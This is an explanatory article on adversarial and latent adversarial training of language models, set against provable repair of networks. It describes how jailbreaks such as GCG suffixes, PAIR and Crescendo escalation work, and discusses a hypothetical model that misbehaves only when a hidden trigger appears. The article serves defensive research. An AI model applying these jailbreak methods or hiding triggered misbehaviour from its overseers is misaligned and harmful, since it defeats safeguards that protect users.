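# Latent and embedding-space adversarial training of language models, and whether it covers regions of failure

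## How language models read text and how adversarial training works

Latent and embedding-space adversarial training is a family of methods for making language models harder to manipulate. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and its developers train it further to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. Some inputs, called jailbreaks, still make the model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training is a defence developed mainly in image recognition. An automated attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail, the developer trains the network on those inputs, and the attacker searches again on the changed network.

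An attacker can search for wordings to use against a language model, or keep the wording fixed and change the numbers that the model computes from it. Embedding-space and latent methods change the numbers. Researchers hope that training on these changes protects against more failures than retraining on a list of known jailbreaks, because even a small range of numbers contains more variations than any list. Provable repair, a separate line of work, corrects a network at every point of a chosen region.

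### From a prompt to the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" to illustrate the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here every word is one token. The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). That row is the token embedding, the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token when it enters the model. In the original 2017 transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. Apart from an added signal for position, "long" gets the same embedding whatever words surround it.

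The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually between 12 and 96 of them, sometimes more. At each token position a layer makes two additions to the vector. An attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from that position and the positions before it, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a further calculation on the vector itself. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

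$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden activation, also called a latent state, which is the model's vector for one token position after layer $\ell$. Because attention brings in information from earlier positions, the hidden activation at "for" can carry information about the whole prompt. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the hidden activation at "it" may contain information about both the chicken and the road, which the embedding of "it" lacks.

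After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation at "for" by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, the next token is "all". The model appends this token to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an attacker can try to increase that single number.

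The embedding table has a limited number of rows, so text can give the model only a limited set of input vectors. The layers, however, can process any vector of the right length. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore feed it vectors that match no token, or change a hidden activation in a middle layer.

### Three kinds of jailbreak

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences in the literature up to August 2026. They also found that a model that strongly refuses plain harmful requests is not necessarily robust to jailbreaks. Most of the attacks that matter for latent and embedding-space training are optimised suffixes, prompts rewritten by another model, or conversations over several turns.

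An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that an algorithm attaches to a harmful request. The best-known algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request unchanged and edits the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. An answer that begins this way tends to go on to comply with the request. The resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna. The search needs a model's weights, but suffixes found on open models often work on other models too. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, compared with 2.1% on Claude.

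*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which produces readable prompts without access to the target's weights. An attacking language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new version. The experiments ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for at most three rounds, so no request took more than 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

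A multi-turn jailbreak can work without any single message looking harmful. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that opens with a general question about a topic and escalates step by step, each time referring back to the model's own replies. Crescendo, carried out by hand with at most four attempts per task, succeeded on all ten test tasks against six of seven chat systems and models, and on nine of ten against the seventh. Later versions automate the conversation. For example, *THRD* (2026) describes a tree search that keeps track of small concessions.

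Human attackers also often use several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt in an ordinary chat window. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. The testers' success rate exceeded 70% against defences whose developers had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. These rates are not fully comparable, since up to three people could try each request, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. Still, a defence that nobody has tested over several turns has an unknown failure rate in multi-turn conversations, which is how most people use these models.

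### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ and a target model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts that the attack produced, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer cut off after $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Everything therefore hangs on $c$, and early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the earlier practice of counting an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked every phrase on a list of typical refusals. An answer of pure nonsense passes that test. Mazeika and colleagues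 found that under phrase matching the choice of $T$ alone could move the ASR by up to 30%.

HarmBench replaced the phrase list with its own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the purpose, and fixed $T$ at 512. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. The classifier counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to fulfil the request, even if the code it wrote is wrong. This rule is meant to measure safety separately from skill.

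StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measures how useful the answer would be to the attacker. It has 313 forbidden prompts and scores each answer between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Usefulness is worth scoring because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. An earlier paper reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also compared automated judges with human ratings on 1,361 answers. On a 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching overrated jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT were both within about 0.02 of the human average.

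StrongREJECT and HarmBench have also performed well in more recent tests, though both make errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on the same human-labelled answers. On the larger of two datasets, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. The best judge, a newer method called JADES that breaks each request into sub-questions, reached 92.3%. On the other dataset, which excludes plain refusals, more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

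The choice of requests also affects the success rate. Of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, an early and popular set, 24 request bomb-making instructions, so a model's weakness on that one topic has a large effect on the total. HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with supporting material, give considerably higher success rates than its plain ones. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna, while Chao and colleagues measured 56%, using a different set of requests and a judge that missed 47% of the jailbreaks human annotators had identified. Rates from different papers may therefore differ by tens of percentage points even when the models are equally safe.

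### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from the perturbation set $S$, which might contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most a fixed amount. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change in $S$ that gives the highest loss. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the average loss under those worst changes as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation.

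Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The attacker starts at a random point in the perturbation set and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. It then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If this step leads outside the set, the projection moves the attacker back to the nearest point in the set. The attacker repeats the process from there, and the developer trains the network on the final point.

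If the loss is small for every change in $S$, by definition no allowed attack succeeds. Projected gradient descent cannot prove that the loss is small throughout $S$, because it finds only the worst point its search reaches. Mądry and colleagues had good experimental reasons to trust it. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered closely with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Their trained networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

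### Why gradients work on vectors but not on tokens

An attacker can change a pixel or a number in an embedding slightly, but can only replace a token with another token. The gradient gives a direction in which to move the embedding of "long", but no other token lies a small step away in that direction. An attacker confined to text therefore has to search over combinations of whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different twenty-token suffixes.

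GCG still uses gradients, but only to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. Gradient estimates are reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so GCG then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the one that works best. It needs many runs of the model to choose each swap, and many swaps to produce a full suffix.

The search is far easier on the vectors themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used gradient steps to adjust all the embeddings of a prompt at once, with no limit on the size of the change. They got Llama 2 7B Chat to begin an agreeing reply to every request in their test set, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. An agreeing opening is a weaker result than a harmful answer that a judge has confirmed. The vectors they found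 don't correspond to words, so an attacker can't type them into a chat window and can use them directly only on a model whose weights are available.

### R2D2: adversarial training on found suffixes

The first attempts to apply adversarial training to chat models saved computation by training on a fixed set of attack prompts instead of searching for new ones as the model changed, but this improved robustness only a little. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, updates the attacks during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2 as the first adversarial training algorithm to improve language models' robustness against a range of attacks.

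A single GCG prompt took 20 minutes to compute on a model with 7 billion parameters, too slow to start afresh at each training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{away}} + L_{\text{toward}} + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

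The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply the suffix was meant to produce. The toward loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The last term is ordinary training on harmless conversations. Without it, Xhonneux and colleagues note, a model can start refusing everything. Every 50 steps, R2D2 replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts to keep the attacks varied. The full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Training on continuous attacks later required much less compute.

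The method worked well against GCG, whose ASR was 5.9% on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B Chat. Conversational quality dropped moderately, with R2D2 scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench against 6.5 for a comparable model. Xhonneux and colleagues later found that the model often refused harmless requests under normal chat formatting. Robustness improved against every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. They suggested that developers may have to train on several attacks at once.

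That remedy lengthens the list of attacks, but each suffix in the pool is still one point in an enormous space of possible prompts. R2D2 corrects the model's behaviour at the points its search reaches. Any correction beyond them is not guaranteed and has to be measured, and the weaker result on PAIR suggests that it weakens with distance. A perturbation set of embeddings or hidden activations is instead a continuous region with infinitely many members, which gradients can search with little compute. Yet a gradient search inside such a region also ends at a single point, and the region around one prompt's vectors may not include the vectors that a rewritten prompt would produce. It remains open whether moving the attack inside the model corrects whole regions of failure or only more points.

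## What it means to repair a whole region of inputs

Provable repair gives an exact meaning to the claim that a change to a network corrects a whole region. An engineer has a trained network that makes known mistakes, writes down what its output should be on certain inputs, and changes the network so that a proof covers the result. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two versions of the task. Pointwise repair concerns a finite list of inputs, such as a hundred misclassified photographs. Polytope repair concerns every input in one or more polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, such as a line segment, a polygon or a box. The repaired network $N'$ must satisfy

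$$A^P N'(x)\le b^P\quad\text{for every polytope }P\text{ on the list and every }x\in P$$

where the matrix $A^P$ and the vector $b^P$ express linear inequalities on the output. For an image classifier, the inequalities might state that the score for "squirrel" is at least as high as the score for any other label. Pointwise repair uses the same condition with single inputs in place of polytopes.

A pointwise repair provides point coverage, meaning correct behaviour at each input on a finite list. A polytope repair provides region coverage, meaning correct behaviour throughout a set of inputs, including those nobody has tried. Even a short line segment contains infinitely many inputs, which no finite list can cover, so Sotoudeh and Thakur use the structure of the network to achieve region coverage.

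### From infinitely many inputs to four key points

Their reduction applies to networks built from simple units such as the ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. A ReLU unit is on when it receives a positive number, which it passes along unchanged, and off when it receives a negative number, which it replaces with zero. The example in the paper is a network with one input, one output and three ReLU units. For inputs between 0 and 2 only two of the units matter, and the network computes

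$$N(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The output falls from 0 to -1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at -1. The engineer wants the output to lie between -0.8 and -0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The network breaks this rule at every $x$ above 0.8.

The repair begins by splitting the region into pieces on which the network is linear. The graph of a ReLU network bends only where a unit switches on or off. Here the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ switches on at $x=1$, so the pieces are 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5.

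On a straight piece, the output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends. If both of those outputs lie between -0.8 and -0.4, every average of them does too. The rule for infinitely many inputs is therefore equivalent to a rule for the four key points 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, where 1 appears twice because it belongs to both pieces. This convexity argument also works in more dimensions, with the corners (vertices) of each piece in place of the ends.

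It remains to find new weights. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weight that leads from the input to the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The outputs at the key points become

$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\Delta,\qquad N'(1)=-1-\Delta,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\Delta$$

The rule at 0.5 requires $\Delta\ge-0.2$, and the rule at 1 requires $\Delta\le-0.2$. Only $\Delta=-0.2$ satisfies both, and it gives outputs of -0.4, -0.8 and -0.7. The full method can also change the other weights in the layer, but this single change is the smallest repair.

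The key point in the middle is essential. If an engineer checked only the two ends of the region and chose $\Delta=-0.15$, the outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 would be acceptable (-0.425 and -0.775), but the output at 1 would still be wrong (-0.85).

There is one complication. In an ordinary network, changing a weight can also move the boundaries between the pieces. If the weight into the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ rises from 1 to 2, the unit switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and the list of key points is out of date. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore run two copies of the network side by side. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The other copy follows that on-off pattern but has the repaired weights, and it produces the output. The boundaries now stay where they were, and the output depends linearly on the weights of whichever single layer the engineer repairs:

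$$N'(x)=N(x)+J^x\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the vector of weight changes in that layer, and $J^x$ contains the rate at which the output at $x$ changes with each weight. Substituting this into the inequalities gives a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers. The solver returns the smallest change to the layer that satisfies every inequality, or proves that no change to that layer alone can do so. In a pointwise test on 752 photographs, fewer than a fifth of which the original network had classified correctly, the solver found repairs for seven of ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on one.

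Pointwise repair works with almost any type of unit, but polytope repair needs piecewise-linear units. That excludes a standard transformer, which uses softmax. The number of linear pieces in a region also grows quickly with the region's dimension, roughly as $m^n$ for $m$ units and $n$ dimensions. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur could split only one- and two-dimensional regions.

### How far the guarantee reaches

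In one experiment, they repaired a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 96.5% of clean images but only 19.5% of images with artificial fog. They drew 100 lines, each from a clean image to its foggy version, and required the correct label at every point on every line. The lines produced 16,024 key points, and repairing the last layer took 18 seconds. Accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images rose to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 5.9 percentage points.

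For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network on an equal number of points sampled from the lines. With the better of two settings, fine-tuning reached 79.5% accuracy on the foggy images and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 3.2 points. The other setting lowered clean accuracy by 31.4 points. The proof held on the lines, but away from them the repaired network did no better than the well-tuned one.

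Provable repair did much better on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One network violated a safety rule in parts of its five-dimensional input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices in 21 seconds. The repaired network satisfied the rule everywhere on those slices. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations elsewhere and introduced no new mistakes on 5,466 inputs that had been correct. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of those violations, but it introduced 650 new mistakes and raised the number of errors on its own training points from 3 to 181.

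### Patches that leave the original network alone

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that a changed weight can alter the output far away from the mistake. They also point out that the two-copy construction can make the output jump at the boundary between two pieces. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original network $f$ and adds a small patch network for each faulty piece $A$:

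$$\hat f(x)=f(x)+h_A(x)$$

The patch combines a support network with a linear correction $p_A(x)=cx+d$, which supplies the change in output. The support network outputs 1 everywhere on $A$ and drops to 0 a short distance outside it, so the correction applies only on and near $A$. A linear program finds the $c$ and $d$ that make the corrected output obey the rule on all of $A$ with the smallest possible change.

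In the paper's example, two inputs each range from 0 to 1, and the output must lie between 0 and 2. On the faulty piece, which has four corners, the network computes $3x_1+x_2-1$, which reaches 3 at the corner $(1,1)$. Fu and Li give the correction $-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2$, which brings that corner down to 2. However, at the corner $(0.2,\,0.4)$ the same correction takes the output from 0 to -0.3, which is too low. A correction of $0.5-0.5x_1-x_2$ works at all four corners. This error in the example doesn't affect the theorem, which requires the rule to hold on the whole piece.

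Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Both methods repaired all 87 faulty pieces. Accuracy was 97.9% before repair, 97.8% after REASSURE and 85.6% after the older method. When they repaired only 10, 20 or 50 pieces, the older method also broke between 4% and 8% of the pieces they had set aside as correct, while REASSURE broke none. But REASSURE's patches added 66 parameters each on average, so the 87 patches together contain more parameters than the original network, which had about 3,000.

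Both guarantees hold only for the region the engineer repaired, which may be much smaller than the region that matters. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on digit images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The region that matters there is a neighbourhood, the set of all images that differ from the original by at most a fixed amount at each pixel. With 784 pixels, this neighbourhood is a box with $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, too many to check individually. Chi and colleagues gave each method only the altered images, and both methods corrected all of them in every run that finished.

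They then attacked the same neighbourhoods again with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At most 2.5% of the neighbourhoods withstood it after Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair, and none did after REASSURE. REASSURE had repaired the whole linear piece around each altered image, which contains infinitely many images, but these pieces were evidently tiny compared with the neighbourhoods. A repair can therefore cover infinitely many inputs and still leave nearly every neighbourhood open to attack.

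### Using a verifier's bound as the loss

Another way to handle a large region is to stop counting corners and compute a sound bound, a limit that the true worst case in the region cannot exceed. The simplest technique is interval bound propagation, which Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use to make a network treat similar people alike. The software starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. If a unit has weights $W_i$ and bias $b$, and the values from the previous layer lie between $\underline z_i$ and $\overline z_i$, the unit's upper limit is

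$$\overline h=b+\sum_i\big(\max(0,W_i)\,\overline z_i+\min(0,W_i)\,\underline z_i\big)$$

Exchanging $\underline z_i$ and $\overline z_i$ gives the lower limit. The resulting range contains every value the unit can take, but it may also include values the unit can't take. In Ma and colleagues' example, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 8 and $x_2$ between -1 and 1. Two units compute $x_1+6x_2$ and $x_1-6x_2$. Each can reach 14, but not at the same time, because the first requires $x_2=1$ and the second requires $x_2=-1$. Interval arithmetic treats the two units' ranges as independent, so it gives -1.8 as the lowest possible output of the network, although the true minimum is -0.6.

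DeepPoly, a more precise technique, keeps track of such connections. It bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain, so that opposing terms can cancel. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the upper bound is a straight line:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) turned bounds of this type into a training method. The method computes a range containing all the network's outputs over the region, and its loss is how far the worst value in that range is from satisfying the rule. Training reduces this loss with ordinary gradient steps, along with a second loss for accuracy. When the first loss reaches zero, every value in the range satisfies the rule. The range may be overestimated, but it includes every real output, so the network satisfies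 the rule for every input in the region.

The overestimate can lead training to correct failures that don't exist. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a driving network that takes an object's speed and direction and must score "report" higher than "ignore" whenever the object is in front and not moving away. Intervals over the whole region allow "ignore" to outscore "report" by up to 11.875. When they halved the range of each input, the largest bound in any of the four resulting parts was 9.125, so no real input could produce a gap of 11.875. Their method keeps splitting the parts with the largest losses as it trains. In the example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with the region split into 76 parts.

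On ACAS Xu, the method made all 36 networks with known violations provably safe, with an average accuracy of 96.1%. Without splitting, it succeeded on about 94% of them. Lin and colleagues also tried training eight networks on individual points, using either 5,000 points sampled from the regions covered by the rules or violations found by a verifier. The second version resembles adversarial training. Both versions failed to enforce the rules in most cases.

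These networks have only five inputs, and the approach worked poorly with more. When Chi and colleagues applied ART to digit images, it usually corrected fewer than a quarter of the altered images and reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Their method, PatchPro, uses a DeepPoly bound as the loss but trains only a small patch for each neighbourhood and leaves the original network unchanged. PatchPro provably repaired every neighbourhood of the digit images, all of them withstood AutoAttack, and accuracy didn't fall.

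PatchPro's results on images outside the repaired neighbourhoods are harder to interpret. On one set of colour photographs, two networks withstood attacks on 93.4% and 88.3% of new images, the same as their accuracy without attacks. But PatchPro had selected the patches for each new image using the network's prediction on the unaltered version. In practice a defender may see only the altered version, and would have to detect the attack and recover the right label before selecting patches.

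### Searching from below and bounding from above

The difference between adversarial training and these methods comes down to the direction in which each can be wrong. Let $M$ be the highest loss anywhere in the region, and let $x_{\text{found}}$ be the point where projected gradient descent ends. Both *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training methods that aim at proofs, treat the loss at that point as a lower bound on $M$. A verification technique such as interval propagation supplies an upper bound $U$:

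$$L(x_{\text{found}})\;\le\;M\;\le\;U$$

A high lower bound proves that the network fails somewhere in the region. If the lower bound is low, the search may have missed a failure, so proving that the region is safe requires a low upper bound. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the network fails, because the bound may be loose.

A small function is enough to see both errors. Take

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)$$

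for $x$ between -1 and 1, and count any value above 1.5 as a failure. The first two terms add up to the distance of $x$ from zero. The third adds a steep rise near the right-hand end, where $g$ reaches 2 at $x=1$. Failures occur only above about 0.955, which is a little over 2% of the region.

A gradient search that starts at -0.1 moves left, because the function rises in that direction. It stops at $x=-1$, where the value is 1 and every allowed step would lower it, and reports no failure. Interval propagation gives each of the three terms a maximum of 1 and adds them up to 3. That is above 1.5, so it can't certify the region, which is the right outcome even though 3 overestimates the function's maximum.

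Without the third term the function is safe, with a true maximum of 1. The gradient search again ends at $x=-1$ with the value 1. Interval arithmetic now gives an upper bound of 2, because it treats $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as if both could reach 1 at the same time, so it still can't certify the region. If the region is split at zero, one of the two terms is always zero on each half, so the bound falls to 1 and the whole region is certified.

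| Method | With the third term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 (fails) | 1 (safe) |
| Gradient search from -0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on the whole region | 3 | 2 |
| Intervals after a split at 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear bounds on the whole region | 2 | 1 |

The gradient search returns the same number for the unsafe function and the safe one, so it can't distinguish them. The linear bounds in the last row use the straight-line formula for the ReLU, which gives $(x+1)/2$ for the first term and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. The $x$ terms cancel when these are added, so the sum is exactly 1 without a split.

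The example understates how well gradient search can work with random restarts. Any start to the right of zero leads to the failure at $x=1$, so ten random starts would all miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. This is why Mądry and colleagues restarted their search so many times. But in a region with thousands of dimensions, nobody knows how small the set of successful starting points might be. Upper bounds are also harder to use there, because they tend to become looser with every layer and splitting a region in every dimension soon becomes impossible.

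Some training methods combine the two kinds of bound. *CTBENCH* describes one that runs a gradient search, then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point it finds. The underestimate and the overestimate partly cancel out, so the resulting loss is often closer to the true worst case, but it is no longer guaranteed to be above it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a related family of losses, which blend lower and upper bounds, "unsound but favourable". After such training, a verifier still has to check the network before anyone can claim region coverage.

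### Three conditions for region coverage

A claim of region coverage depends on containment, a sound bound over the region, and a definition of failure precise enough to check.

Containment means that the region includes everything one wants to defend against. This is easy to ensure for a region of inputs, but harder for a region of hidden activations, because someone has to show which activations the inputs can produce. Ma and colleagues do this by propagating intervals from the inputs through the earlier layers. The resulting box provably encloses every activation that the chosen inputs produce, and they use it to repair the last layer. Chi and colleagues found such a calculation too slow for large image networks, so they attacked each image many times, recorded the activations and drew the smallest box around them. Another image in the same neighbourhood may produce an activation outside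 this box, so they don't claim a proof, although every repaired neighbourhood withstood AutoAttack in their tests on two such networks. For a language model, the activations that matter are reachable states, meaning internal states that some text prompt produces. Whether the regions used in latent training include the right ones is a separate question.

The bound must hold for every input in the region. Many failed attacks are useful evidence, but they only raise confidence in a lower bound. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies changes to small language models, proves that no finite, deterministic test of a model's outputs alone can certify that a skill is gone.

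Finally, a verifier needs a definition of failure that it can evaluate. The repairs described here all used inequalities between numbers in the output, and even a small departure from that form can cause difficulty. One ACAS Xu rule allowed either of two recommendations, but a linear program can't express an either-or condition, so at each key point Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network scored better. "Gives harmful help" is much further from an inequality. HarmBench defines it by the verdict of a separate classifier. A developer could substitute something easier to calculate, such as an upper limit on the probability of one particular harmful reply, but the model could then stay under the limit everywhere in the region and still give the same help in different words.

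## The argument for perturbing internal states instead of prompts

Researchers proposed attacks on internal states before jailbreaks of chat models were a common concern. They worried that a model could behave well in every test and later behave badly on an input that nobody could have tried in advance.

### From worst-case guarantees to latent adversarial training

Adversarial training can remove a bad behaviour only if the adversary finds inputs that cause it, a problem the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in a 2019 post on worst-case guarantees. His example is a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Even an adversary who knows this can't write the input, but someone may publish the factors while the model is in use.

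*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed Christiano's remedy, which makes the adversary's job easier by letting it supply a description of an input instead of a concrete input. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano required that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and that it remains feasible for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. Allowing more pseudo-inputs makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. No model could pass if the adversary could describe "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", so Christiano excluded such descriptions.

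Hubinger preferred to allow them and weight each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true. The penalty during training is then roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input fitting the description turns up in use. A description that no real input will ever fit counts for nothing. But someone has to estimate the second probability without running the model on such an input, which requires an understanding of the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance without much better tools for reading them.

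In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a version that an algorithm could carry out. The model in training, called the Agent, processes an ordinary input. The adversary, called the Surgeon, then changes some of the Agent's hidden activations to make its output as bad as possible, for instance by following the gradient. The developer trains the Agent to behave well despite the change. In the RSA-2048 case, the Agent must contain a switch that turns bad behaviour on, and the Surgeon only has to find and flip it, which doesn't require knowing the factors.

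Jermyn saw that an unrestricted Surgeon can always make the Agent fail. If the Agent is being trained never to write the word "kill", for example, the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word, whatever the Agent has learned. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

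In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit all three posts and test the idea on networks that include a language model with 7 billion parameters. They attack internal states only as a way to train the model to handle ordinary inputs that developers failed to foresee. They state that they aren't defending against someone who can alter those states directly.

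### The case as a deduction

Written out in full, the hope that internal training covers a whole region of prompts rests on three premises:

1. A prompt affects the answer only through the internal states it produces, taken at all positions, including those of the generated answer.
2. The perturbed region contains the states of all the prompts one wants to defend against.
3. No state in the region leads to failure.

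It follows that none of those prompts leads to failure. The deduction is valid, so if its premises were true, a developer could get region coverage over text while working only with vectors. The second premise is the containment condition from provable repair.

Casper and colleagues make a weaker claim than this. They call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that training on them may support stronger assurances. In optimisation, a relaxed problem drops some constraints but keeps every option in the original problem. A latent attacker with no limits has every option a text attacker has, because it can choose the internal states that any prompt would produce. If the developer caps the size of the change to those states, the attacker may lose some of these options, and the attack may no longer be a relaxation.

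### Which states carry the prompt

The first premise follows from the transformer's design, provided that the list of states is complete. This is easy to check at the embedding layer, because every calculation after the lookup uses only the sequence of vectors. Two inputs with the same sequence therefore give the same next-token probabilities.

To imitate a different prompt exactly, an attacker working deeper in the network must change the vectors at the prompt positions and also the vector at each answer position as the answer grows. Suppose the attacker works after layer 4 on a prompt of 20 tokens, and the model has already written three tokens of its answer. The later layers receive 23 vectors, and the three at the answer positions already contain information about the prompt because attention in layers 1 to 4 brought it there. If the attacker changes only the 20 vectors at the prompt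 positions, the other three still contain information about the original prompt, and the combination may not match any prompt.

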